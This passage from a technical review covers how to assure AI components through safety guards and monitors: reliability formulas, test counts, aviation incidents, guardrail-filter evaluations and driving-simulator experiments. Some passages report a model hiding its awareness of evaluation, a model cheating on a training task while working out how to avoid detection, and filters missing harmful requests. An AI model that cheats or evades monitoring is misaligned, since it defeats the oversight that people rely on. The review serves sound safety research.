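risk ≤ *c*₁ × (*M*₁ + *F*_A × *P*₁) + *c*₂ × (*M*₂ + *F*₂ × *P*₂).

Here *c*₁ is the cost of a missed demand and *c*₂ the cost of a spurious intervention. Shared equipment, such as a common sensor, causes missed demands at rate *M*₁ and spurious interventions at rate *M*₂. *F*_A is the failure rate of the AI component. *P*₁ is the chance that the guard's design has a fault that makes it miss demands, and *P*₂ is the chance that it has a fault that causes spurious interventions. *F*₂ is the rate at which a guard with the second kind of fault would intervene spuriously.

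The part of the model that covers spurious interventions does not include *F*_A, so improving the AI component does not reduce them. Littlewood and Rushby think that one in a thousand is a useful value for *P*₁, but that *P*₂ may have to be as low as one in a million where a spurious intervention is dangerous. *P*₂ can be higher if testing shows that *F*₂ is small, or if engineers make the intervention itself less harmful.

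An unnecessary intervention can do harm, as it did on American Airlines Flight 903 on 12 May 1997. The aircraft, an Airbus A300, stalled several times and rolled violently. A monitor was designed to treat a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as impossible, and therefore as a sign that one of the aircraft's data links had failed. The roll rates were real, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

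The monitor did exactly what its designers intended, so a correct proof that it met its specification would not have helped. The designers had wrongly taken a high roll rate as evidence of a failed data link. How well a measurement indicates danger varies from one occasion to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby want assessors to treat it in terms of reliability, not perfection. An assessor who estimates *p*_B from code quality alone will not account for this variation.

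Trying to avoid false alarms can also disable a guard. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers chose this rule to prevent false alarms. The rule made the alarm depend on the same faulty health assessment that had put the wrong computer in charge. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have given an earlier warning and probably few false ones.

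### Settling for almost perfect

Failure-free tests are weak evidence of perfection, because a guard that fails once in a billion demands would pass them too. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, calling a system *quasi-perfect* if its probability of failure on demand is at most some tiny number *ε*. For example, a reactor protection system might expect two demands a year for 50 years. With an *ε* of one in 10,000, it has a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands correctly, so in practice it would behave like a perfect one.

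If *p*_B is now the chance that the guard is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(accident on a given occasion) ≤ *ε*(1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B.

When *ε* is zero, this is Littlewood and Rushby's result. The additional term covers the rare failures of a nearly perfect guard.

Tests can raise confidence in quasi-perfection, but only slowly unless analysis of the design has already given the assessor good reason for confidence. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with figures loosely based on an experiment in which 6 of 27 versions of a program passed extensive tests without a failure. If an assessor puts the chance of perfection at 22%, 100,000 failure-free tests reduce the upper limit on *p*_B from 78% to 74%. If the assessor starts at 90%, the same tests reduce the limit from 10% to 2.5%.

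### Doubt about the calculation itself

An assessor who claims a very small probability may simply be wrong about the argument behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) expresses this as a formula:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*),

where *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the safety argument is sound. The paper applies it to particle colliders. Experts had failed to notice a significant flaw in the safety argument for one called RHIC. Suppose an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 10,000 that the argument is flawed and, if so, one chance in a thousand of disaster. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the advertised figure. Making the original calculation more precise would not reduce it.

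Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, make the same case about engineered systems and cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent case where a claim proved wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that intensive and expensive analyses can be wrong even when everybody is honest.

An example from Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) shows how much even modest doubt matters. An assessor is 90% confident that the chance of a mishap on each mission is one in a million, and has no evidence about what happens if that is wrong. The most cautious assumption is that a mishap would then be certain. The upper limit is therefore

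0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1,

which is 100,000 times the claimed figure. Nobody really expects one flight in ten to crash. But the assessor needs evidence to rule it out, and the evidence for the one-in-a-million claim is no help in the cases where that claim is false.

Bishop and colleagues suggest *fall-back arguments*, which support a more modest claim that would still hold if the main one failed. If separate evidence showed that the chance of a mishap was at most one in 1,000 even then, the limit in the example would fall from one in 10 to about one in 10,000. For a guarded system, a mechanical stop on the valve could support such an argument, because it limits the danger even if the analysis of the guard is wrong.

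The limit also falls as the system operates safely. In a worst-case calculation, a thousand missions without a mishap would reduce it from 0.1 to about 0.00004, even without a fall-back argument. Bishop and colleagues use this calculation to strengthen the case for allowing critical systems into early operation, when the limit is highest. The calculation assumes that future missions resemble past ones. An AI component retrained every few months may never build up such a record unless the operator can show that the earlier experience still applies.

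Doubts about separate parts also add up. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" from Littlewood and Povyakalo. If an assessor is 95% confident that *p*_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that *p*_B is too, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the product of the two is below one in 100 million.

### Whether anyone can measure an AI component's failure probability

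Most of these formulas need a failure probability for the AI component, but a widely repeated statement suggests that nobody can supply one: "Currently no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". Hansen, writing in the American technology outlet MeriTalk, attributed the statement to a recent NRC report. The source is a September 2024 joint paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators, which carries a disclaimer that it is neither a requirement nor guidance.

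In the next sentence of the original, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that the architecture of the surrounding system may have to provide the integrity that the AI component lacks. Hansen omits this and lists performance tracking, security measures and repeated testing as the solutions. In context, the statement is more an argument for guards and other protective layers than an argument against using AI.

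That claim, taken literally, was too strong even in 2024. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for ONR itself, had included an appendix on supporting reliability claims with conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious way of combining prior beliefs with test results. Salako and Zhao (2022) then showed how to allow for doubts about whether test results are independent, using a nuclear protection system as an example.

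*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) is a more direct counterexample because it gives a method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component, in this case a classifier in a self-driving vehicle. It treats the classifier's probabilities of false positives and false negatives as separate unknowns, then calculates the greatest doubt about the classifier's accuracy that an assessor could still justify after seeing it operate. However, the method assumes that every classification comes from the same stable mix of conditions, within a fixed part of the vehicle's operation.

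The regulators' statement still applies to those assumptions. Adelard noted in March 2026 that failures on inputs unlike the training data may be very difficult to quantify, and that retraining may change how likely they are. An assessor can therefore defend a failure rate for one version of an AI component in familiar conditions, but nobody has a general method for extending that rate to unfamiliar conditions or to the next version. A possibly perfect guard makes this gap tolerable, because the chance that it ever misses a demand does not depend on how often the AI component fails. A guard that uses learned perception has the same gap, so its assessor must estimate two uncertain failure rates and the covariance between them.

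## Tests of the guard alone: what its interventions can and cannot show

The accident-rate calculation requires a figure for how often the guard misses a demand. Engineers can measure this directly by giving the guard demands and counting the misses. They can do so on a laboratory bench, with no AI component present and nobody at risk, and can test a simple guard thousands of times. It is much less clear whether the results can show that the whole system is safe.

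### Running the test

To test the coolant guard, engineers put its thermometer in a bath of hot liquid and control the bath's temperature. In the dangerous cases, the bath passes 330 °C and keeps getting hotter. In the harmless cases, it fluctuates around 325 °C, and the guard should do nothing. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Guard intervenes | Guard does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous case | Correct intervention, if it comes in time | Missed demand |
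| Harmless case | Spurious intervention | Correct inaction |

Engineers have to define "in time" before they start testing. A trip at 335 °C counts as a missed demand because the vessel in the plant would still have reached 351 °C, even though the trip looks like a success on the bench.

The dangerous cases give the probability of failure on demand, and the harmless ones give the rate of spurious interventions. The two are best kept separate, because a guard that shut the plant down every time would get all the dangerous cases right, and would also score well overall if most of the test cases were dangerous.

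### How many tests are enough

Suppose a guard fails on a fraction *p* of demands. It handles one randomly chosen demand correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent demands in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Engineers want that second probability to be no more than some small figure *α*, so that a guard this bad would rarely get through the whole test. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to *α* and taking logarithms gives

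*n* = ln(*α*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a claim that the guard's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, *p* is 0.001 and *α* is 0.05. The formula gives 2,994.2, so the guard must pass 2,995 tests without a failure. The table gives the number of failure-free tests needed for other claims.

| Failure probability below | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
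| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A claim ten times stronger needs about ten times as many tests. For the 1-in-1,000 claim, a test plan that allows one failure needs 4,742 tests instead of 2,995. If the engineers repair the guard after a failure, they have a new guard and must start counting again.

"95% confidence" means that a guard with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. People easily misread it as a 95% chance that this particular guard is good enough, but that chance also depends on what the engineers knew about the design beforehand.

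If each test of the coolant guard takes ten minutes, running 2,995 tests continuously takes three weeks, and running 46,050 takes more than ten months. Engineers could finish in minutes by feeding simulated readings straight into the logic, but this would not test the thermometer.

The formula also assumes that each test is an independent draw from the demands the guard will meet. Fixed logic gives the same answer to the same input, so heating the bath at the same rate 2,995 times tests the logic only once, though the repetition may reveal a loose wire.

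### The argument that guard evidence is enough

If a working guard keeps the system safe whatever the AI component does, then safety depends only on whether the guard works. The University of York's white paper argues that if stall protection on an unmanned aircraft prevents a stall whatever the AI component commands, we can show that the aircraft will not stall without showing that the AI component flies well. Cofer similarly claims that, in runtime assurance generally, the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture ensures that this does not affect safety.

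The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the words "whatever the AI component does", which no number of tests can establish. An AI component that picks one of ten valve positions every second can produce 10^60 different sequences in a minute, so 46,050 tests are a tiny sample. This premise needs a proof that covers all outputs, or a physical limit such as the stop on the valve. Adelard thinks showing every possible output to be safe is feasible only when the outputs are simple or physical constraints apply. Tests of the guard provide evidence for the other premise, that the equipment on site behaves as the analysis assumes.

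### Missed demands and untested ones

A log of interventions from a working plant is weaker evidence than a bench test, where engineers know when each demand occurs. Suppose the log lists 40 shutdowns in five years, all justified. Every time the guard acted, it needed to. But it may have missed another 20 demands that the vessel survived because a pump restarted or an operator noticed in time, and the log would not include them. To detect such misses, engineers need a separate record of demands, for instance from a second thermometer with its own recorder.

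With a text filter, a missed demand may leave no visible trace. The operator can have people read a random sample of the requests it let through. If they read 1,000 and find nothing harmful, the same formula supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 0.3% of those requests are harmful. If the service lets through a million requests a day, up to about 3,000 of them could still be harmful.

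Bench tests have a different weakness, because engineers choose the demands and may not choose ones like those in the plant. Suppose the coolant guard's thermometer lags four seconds behind the true temperature. The engineers heat the bath slowly, at 0.1 °C a second, so the reading is only 0.4 °C too low and the guard passes all 2,995 tests. In the plant, a new AI component heats the vessel at 2 °C a second, and the reading is 8 °C too low. The guard trips at a reading of 330 °C, when the vessel is at 338 °C, and the temperature peaks at 354 °C. The tests correctly showed that the guard works when heating is slow, but they didn't cover heating this fast.

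### Recovery, missing hazards and side effects

The bath test ends when the guard sends the shutdown signal, so it does not show that the valves move, the pumps run or the heat leaves the vessel. If a guard detects 99.9% of demands and the recovery action then succeeds 98% of the time, the guard as a whole fails on about 2.1% of demands, 21 times the rate that a test of detection alone would measure. Engineers can extend the test to the real valves and pumps, but may be reluctant to shut down a real plant 2,995 times.

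The guard may also work perfectly against the wrong set of hazards, just as an aircraft with flawless stall protection can still fly into a hill. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, in which engineers check that the system meets its safety requirements. It traces all accidents of modern aircraft to requirements that failed to deal with some hazard.

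Their example is MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The developers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor, and tests with correct sensor readings would not have revealed the omission. MCAS is an awkward precedent for York's example because it also intervened to keep the nose from rising too far, and its spurious interventions led to fatal crashes.

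A guard can introduce hazards of its own even when the design is sensible. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system for an aircraft's electronics bay. Engineers who add one must also consider what happens if it fails.

Correct interventions can do harm too if there are enough of them. Suppose the coolant vessel can withstand 500 rapid coolings in its lifetime, and the AI component causes one justified shutdown a week. The vessel would reach its limit in less than ten years. Engineers testing the guard alone would count every shutdown as a success, and they could not predict how many there would be, because that depends on the AI component.

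### When guard evidence suffices

Defenders of guard-level evidence can answer several of these objections. Engineers do not have to guess what the AI component will do if physics limits how severe a demand can be. If nothing can heat the vessel faster than 2 °C a second, they can test the guard at that rate, at slower rates, and from awkward starting temperatures. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few external measurements are often enough to define a safe region. Engineers protect a reactor core by measuring flows, temperatures, pressures and nuclear activity, without knowing in detail what is happening inside.

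The objection about missing hazards also applies to whole-system tests, which can leave out a hazard just as easily, but these tests at least have a chance of revealing behaviour that the testers did not expect.

Putting the argument and the replies together, evidence about the guard can be enough if all of these conditions hold:

- The claim covers only named hazards that the guard can measure.
- A proof or a physical limit shows that a working guard prevents those hazards whatever the AI component does.
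- The tests include the recovery action and the worst demands that are physically possible.
- The AI component cannot disable or bypass the guard, and no common cause can defeat both.
- Interventions are harmless however often they happen.
- The guard is reliable enough for the highest possible rate of demands.

The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the coolant plant takes a day to restart after a shutdown, so the AI component can cause at most 365 demands a year. To keep accidents below one in ten thousand years, the guard may fail on no more than one demand in 3.65 million. Showing this at 95% confidence by testing would take about 11 million failure-free tests, or just over 200 years at ten minutes each. The operator therefore needs strong evidence from the guard's design, or evidence, which tests of the guard can't provide, that the AI component causes far fewer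 than 365 demands a year.

Even for a guard made of a thermometer and a few lines of logic, a count of successful interventions is only part of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby say that "testing is not enough" for any critical system, because engineers also need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties they require. The six conditions are realistic for a plant with a simple guard and a well-understood process, but much less so for a car whose guard has to recognise pedestrians.

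### Filters around language models

Guard-only evidence for a chatbot is easy to collect, but it cannot cover a worst case, because nothing like a maximum heating rate limits what a user can type. The recovery action is to refuse, which is easy to carry out. To test the filter, a tester collects harmful and harmless requests, has people or other models label them, runs them through the filter and counts the verdicts.

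*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports this kind of test on ten publicly available guardrail models, using 1,445 prompts. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly, and the worst classified 38.0% correctly. A filter that blocked every prompt would have scored over 60%, because more than 60% of the prompts were harmful.

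The overall scores also do not separate missed harmful prompts from false refusals. Meta's LlamaGuard models allowed 97 to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5 to 21.8% of the harmful ones, so a supplier could have made them look excellent by reporting only false refusals.

Young wrote 145 of the prompts for the study and took the other 1,300 from public collections. Qwen3Guard was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. For one of IBM's Granite Guardian models, the gap was only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some of the models were trained on the public prompts, which would have raised their scores on them.

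That may be right, but the two sets of prompts are not quite comparable. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, while the public ones included hundreds of harmless conversations, which a permissive filter gets right just by letting most things through. The new prompts may also have been harder. Whatever the explanation, the 85.3% score was a poor guide to how Qwen3Guard would do on unfamiliar requests. It got about two thirds of the new prompts wrong, which is far short of 2,995 successes in a row.

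Two of the ten models also sometimes wrote harmful content instead of giving a verdict.

### Misses on the requests that matter

Language models already refuse many harmful requests, so a filter adds little by blocking those. The filter matters when it blocks harmful requests that the model would have answered, but testing the filter alone can't identify which requests those are.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured a model's responses to harmful requests separately from monitors' ability to detect those requests. The study used 647 harmful requests, each in three versions with the same intent, and gave every version to Google's Gemma-4-31B eight times. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were text classifiers, and three read the model's internal activity.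 Karne set each threshold so that the monitor would wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations.

The model answered 340 of the 647 requests in one version and far fewer in the other two. The table gives the share of requests that each monitor flagged in the version with 340 answers.

| Monitor | Of 307 requests the model refused | Of 340 requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
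| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that the model would have refused anyway than of those it would have answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. A test of the linear probe alone would have shown it catching 43% of harmful requests, twice its rate on the requests the model would have answered. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the requests in the version where the model answered only 12 of them. The car with a camera-based guard that fails in fog has the same problem, but Karne measured the overlap between the guard's failures and the model's instead of assuming it.

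Karne checked whether the model answered these requests because they were milder, using 344 requests that the model refused in one version and answered in another. For 297 of them, two independent graders both judged at least one of the answers harmful. Depending on the monitor, between 153 and 321 of the 344 got through to the model and received an answer.

Adding more monitors helped little. When Karne combined all seven and kept false alarms at 1%, 184 of the 344 requests got through, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. On this evidence, buying filters from several suppliers does not guarantee much diversity.

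Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on the different versions of harmful requests. This raised the share of answered requests it caught from 24% to 98%, but it also flagged more harmless text. When the training also included matching harmless examples, it caught 89%. Retraining can therefore close at least part of the gap, provided someone has measured it.

### The cost of false refusals

The share of a filter's interventions that are correct depends partly on how many of the requests it receives are harmful. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 900 of those. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the filter will also block 9,990 harmless requests, so about eleven out of every twelve interventions will be spurious. If a tester ran the same filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, almost all its interventions would be correct.

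Loosening the threshold catches more requests but causes many false alarms. When Karne set the text classifiers to flag 10% of ordinary conversations, they still missed more than a third of the 344 requests. On average, they also still caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones.

A guard can also judge the model's answer as well as the user's request, because an alarming question may get a harmless answer. *Safe responses matter* (2026) proposes OutGuard, a guard of this kind for models that handle both images and text. The model drafts an answer, several small classifiers read the model's internal activity at different layers, and the guard blocks the answer if most of them classify it as harmful. This is meant to avoid the false refusals of filters that check only the request. A tester can't evaluate such a guard on requests alone, because a real model has to produce the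 answers.

According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers examine the request and the answer together and focus on chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological risks, while Google DeepMind's examine only requests and focus on cyberattacks. In Google DeepMind's tests, known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method. Both designs target misuse by people, and neither addresses a model that learns to evade its own monitor.

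Attackers also undermine the formula for failure-free tests. It assumes that demands arrive at random, but attackers look for the ones that the filter misses. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for such gaps, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) acknowledge that it may face attackers more sophisticated than these methods can simulate.

### Learned judges and monitors that read a model's internal activity

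Many guards around AI agents use a second language model as a judge. *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective* (Brown, 2026) separates the claim that such a guard is in place, which is about architecture, from the claim that it works, which is about evidence. One system that Brown describes can prove cryptographically that a guardrail ran, but its developers admit that the guardrail may still have been wrong. Brown wants independent tests of the judge over a stated range of conditions. Brown runs a company that sells independent AI assurance, but the argument holds regardless, because a judge's approval of an agent's action is only as reliable as the judge's own record.

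The newest monitors use a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to build them. One copy of a language model turns a snapshot of the original's internal activity into a description in ordinary words. A second copy then tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

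This could expose problems that a text filter would miss. In a pre-release test of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model recognised it was being evaluated but did not say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes another case, in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and its internal activity showed it working out how to avoid detection.

Such a monitor is hard to test because nobody has a known correct account of what a model is thinking to compare its output with, whereas engineers can check the coolant guard's thermometer against a better one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to check their case studies with other interpretability methods, and their training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. In its *Technical primer* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute similarly warns that many AI monitoring techniques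 are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

Anthropic already runs monitors that work by translating a model's internal activity into text. In an update from 3 December 2026, Lindsey says that these monitors are increasingly necessary because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

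## Experiments that run the AI and the guard together

An experiment that runs the AI component and the guard together can measure how often the guard has to act and how often it fails. It can also show whether a guard that works well with one version of the AI component still works well with the next.

In theory, updating the AI component can change the share of hazards the guard misses. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) investigated whether this happens when a real neural network learns to drive. They found no earlier study of the question.

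### A driving controller at five stages of training

The car drives around a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network trained by trial and error does all the driving. The guard contains no machine learning and uses a simulated lidar, a sensor the network does not use. It compares two successive scans to find objects ahead and estimate how fast the car is approaching them. It brakes if the car gets too close to stop comfortably.

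Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of its training, C1 to C5, and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips. The trips covered every combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The lightest traffic had 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and the heaviest had twice as many of each.

Every trip ran twice, first with the guard off until the car crashed or reached its destination. The simulator then replayed the same driving with the guard on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. At its top speed of 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in two seconds, and a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. Without this restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the run would not have tested whether the guard could handle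 it.

Each crash in the first run is a demand, so the experiment counts missed demands as well as successful interventions. The table gives the results averaged over the four traffic levels.

| Version | Crashes per km, guard off | Share the guard prevented | Crashes per km, guard on |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.26 |
| C2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 |
| C3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.22 |
| C4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.21 |
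| C5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.17 |

The guard made every version of the car safer. Without the guard, C5 drove best and crashed 31% less often than C2, but with the guard it crashed 13% more often. The reversal was largest on trips with twice as many vehicles and the usual number of pedestrians, where C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the guard and 18% more often with it.

If engineers had measured the guard's success rate with C2 and assumed it would be the same with C5, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the actual rate of 0.174. The same assumption would have worked for the update from C1 to C2, because the guard's success rate barely changed. Engineers could not have determined which of the two updates was dangerous by testing the guard alone.

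### How a better driver made a less safe car

Separating the crashes the guard prevented from those it missed helps explain the reversal. On the trips with extra vehicles, C2 would have crashed 0.69 times per kilometre without the guard. The guard prevented 0.52 crashes per kilometre and missed 0.17. For C5, it prevented 0.31 and missed 0.20. Training had removed about two fifths of the crashes that the guard would have prevented anyway, but the crashes it missed became more common.

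In the lightest traffic, preventable crashes fell by more than half and the others hardly changed. A possible explanation is that a network that learns to brake for a stationary car ahead avoids crashes that the lidar guard would also have prevented. Learning this does not help when a vehicle pulls out from the side too late for braking to prevent a crash.

Karne's results with language models fit this pattern, since each filter caught a smaller share of the harmful requests that the model would have answered than of harmful requests overall. But Karne compared requests to one model, whereas Terrosi and colleagues compared successive versions of an AI component. They also suggest that developers could make the problem worse by using the guard's alerts in training, because the network would learn to avoid exactly the hazards that the guard can detect.

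### How much a small simulation can support

The experiment shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often. Terrosi and colleagues took all five versions from one course of training, and their tables give no margins of error. In the lightest traffic, C5 with the guard crashed 0.125 times per kilometre and C2 crashed 0.120 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The 18% gap in heavier traffic is more convincing, but it comes from a single pair of networks.

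All five also drove very badly, and even C5 crashed about once every 2.4 kilometres without the guard. This made crashes easy to count, but a car that is ready for the road will have other weaknesses. The experiment also counts scraping a fence at walking pace the same as hitting a group of pedestrians at full speed.

False alarms could do no harm in this simulation, because the guard's brakes worked only just before a crash. The guard raised false alarms in between 0.4% and 1% of the simulation's steps. At ten steps a second, 0.5% is about three steps a minute, though one alarm may last several steps. A real car that braked hard this often would eventually be hit from behind, so the experiment probably makes the guard look better than it is. It may also exaggerate C2's advantage over C5, because C5 set off slightly fewer false alarms.

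Terrosi and colleagues claim that a safety argument cannot assume such surprises are rare or impossible, though they do not claim that their numbers carry over to real cars. They conclude that engineers must test the AI component and the guard together after every change to the AI component, which is much more work than testing them separately.

That conclusion is right for a guard that misses a quarter of its demands, but less clearly so for the coolant guard, which engineers can test against the worst physically possible demand. After an update, they mainly need to check that the worst case has not changed.

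### An aircraft that steers by camera

Because good AI components rarely need the guard to step in, Cofer and other engineers at Collins Aerospace experimented with bad ones. For their taxiing system, which steers by camera, they trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The networks steered badly in the unfamiliar light and shadows.

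The guard combines satellite, image-processing and inertial monitors and can slow or stop the aircraft. It takes into account both the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest if it began to stop now. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, and is used only to help the aircraft return to normal after a temporary intervention.

Cofer shows runs without and with the guard, and the aircraft stays safe in the runs with it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a research review by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), reports that the guard prevented every runway exit in the test set.

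A perfect record is hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs. The failures also suited this guard, because afternoon shadows can confuse a camera but do not affect satellite positioning. A harder test would have removed the satellite signal as well, leaving the guard to rely partly on conventional image processing, which the same shadows might confuse.

### NASA's maps of where the network fails

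NASA researchers studied a similar taxiing system in the X-Plane flight simulator, but focused on when the network fails. Each simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes, so they could not try every combination of conditions. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, describe how a statistical tool called SYSAI chooses the runs. After each run, SYSAI updates a model of where the system succeeds and fails, then picks a new run near the boundary between the two, where another result is most informative.

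A run failed if the aircraft strayed too far from the centre line. With a limit of 30 feet, almost every run failed. With 40 feet, about half succeeded, and with a wide enough limit, all runs succeeded. Runs that started left of the centre line tended to do much better than those that started right of it. This gave the designers a reason to re-examine the training images, the camera position and the steering controller.

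The researchers then varied the time of day. The network, trained on images from nine in the morning, worked satisfactorily only from about nine until one. Earlier, the images were too dark, and by three the aircraft's own shadow lay across the runway. The researchers also simulated dirt on the lens by blacking out a small square of the image. The square did little harm in most places, but it was dangerous near the horizon and near the front wheel, areas the network probably used to locate the runway markings.

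SYSAI's results become rules for a second tool, R2U2, which monitors the aircraft as it moves. One rule prohibits operation outside certain hours. Another raises an alarm if the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and keeps pointing further right for more than ten seconds. To handle dirt, a conventional program finds the blocked part of the image, and R2U2 compares it with the map of dangerous places so that it doesn't have to react to every speck.

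He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, extend the design to two networks. The networks misestimate the aircraft's position in different parts of the runway, but both steer it satisfactorily because the steering controller tolerates moderate errors. The first network is better overall but more sensitive to dirt. When dirt covers a critical part of the image, the guard switches to the second network, or to a conventional fallback if neither network is good enough.

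This switching is a clever way to avoid unnecessary stops, but neither NASA paper reports results both with and without it, so they don't show how many failures it prevents. He and Schumann say the monitor provides assurance that the chosen network performs safely, even though the network itself has no assurance. That assurance can be no better than the map and the rules that engineers derive from it. In their results, performance drops after 2 p.m., but the corresponding rule lets the system run until 2:30. The map also covers only the failures that someone thought to simulate.

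### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A rule that bans afternoon taxiing assumes that a network makes mistakes when its input differs from its training data. Many monitors make the same assumption and flag such inputs, a task called *out-of-distribution detection*. But a network can do well on unfamiliar inputs, as the NASA network did when it learned from nine o'clock images and performed even better around noon. Networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs. The image classifier used in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) still got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong after training.

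It is also unclear what counts as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened a set of test images, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. These figures don't show where the images stop being familiar. The researchers argue that a monitor should instead detect wrong outputs, which they call *out-of-model-scope detection*. This target is clear whenever the correct answers are known, but it depends on the network, because two networks trained on the same data can make different mistakes.

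The researchers measured the gap between the two targets by imagining a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has built one, but they knew which images they had added to each test set, so they could work out exactly what it would reject. They tried 27 test sets with two network designs. In some sets the added images showed new kinds of object, in others they were blurred, brightened or pixelated, and in the rest they had been altered to deceive the network.

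The perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the trials with new kinds of object. It did worse on the other sets, where it also rejected many images the network had classified correctly.

The gap could be much wider in operation, where unfamiliar inputs may be rare. Suppose a car's network processes 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It gets half of the unfamiliar images wrong (50 errors) and 1% of the familiar ones (99 errors). A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject all 100, catching 50 errors and discarding 50 correct answers. It would miss the 99 errors on familiar images, which are about two thirds of the total.

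Choosing the wrong target can also lead engineers to choose the wrong monitor. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, the ranking depended on whether they counted unfamiliar images or errors. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those that the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving out the wrong ones raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no additional false alarms. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard, under which a good monitor rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, however familiar the input is.

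*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the network's internal activity contains the meaningful features on which its answer normally depends. If they are absent, the system should discard the answer, even when the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high. The monitor could catch errors as well as answers that are correct only by luck. A test that counts only errors would score the rejection of a lucky guess as a false alarm.

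### A monitor that learns from degraded images

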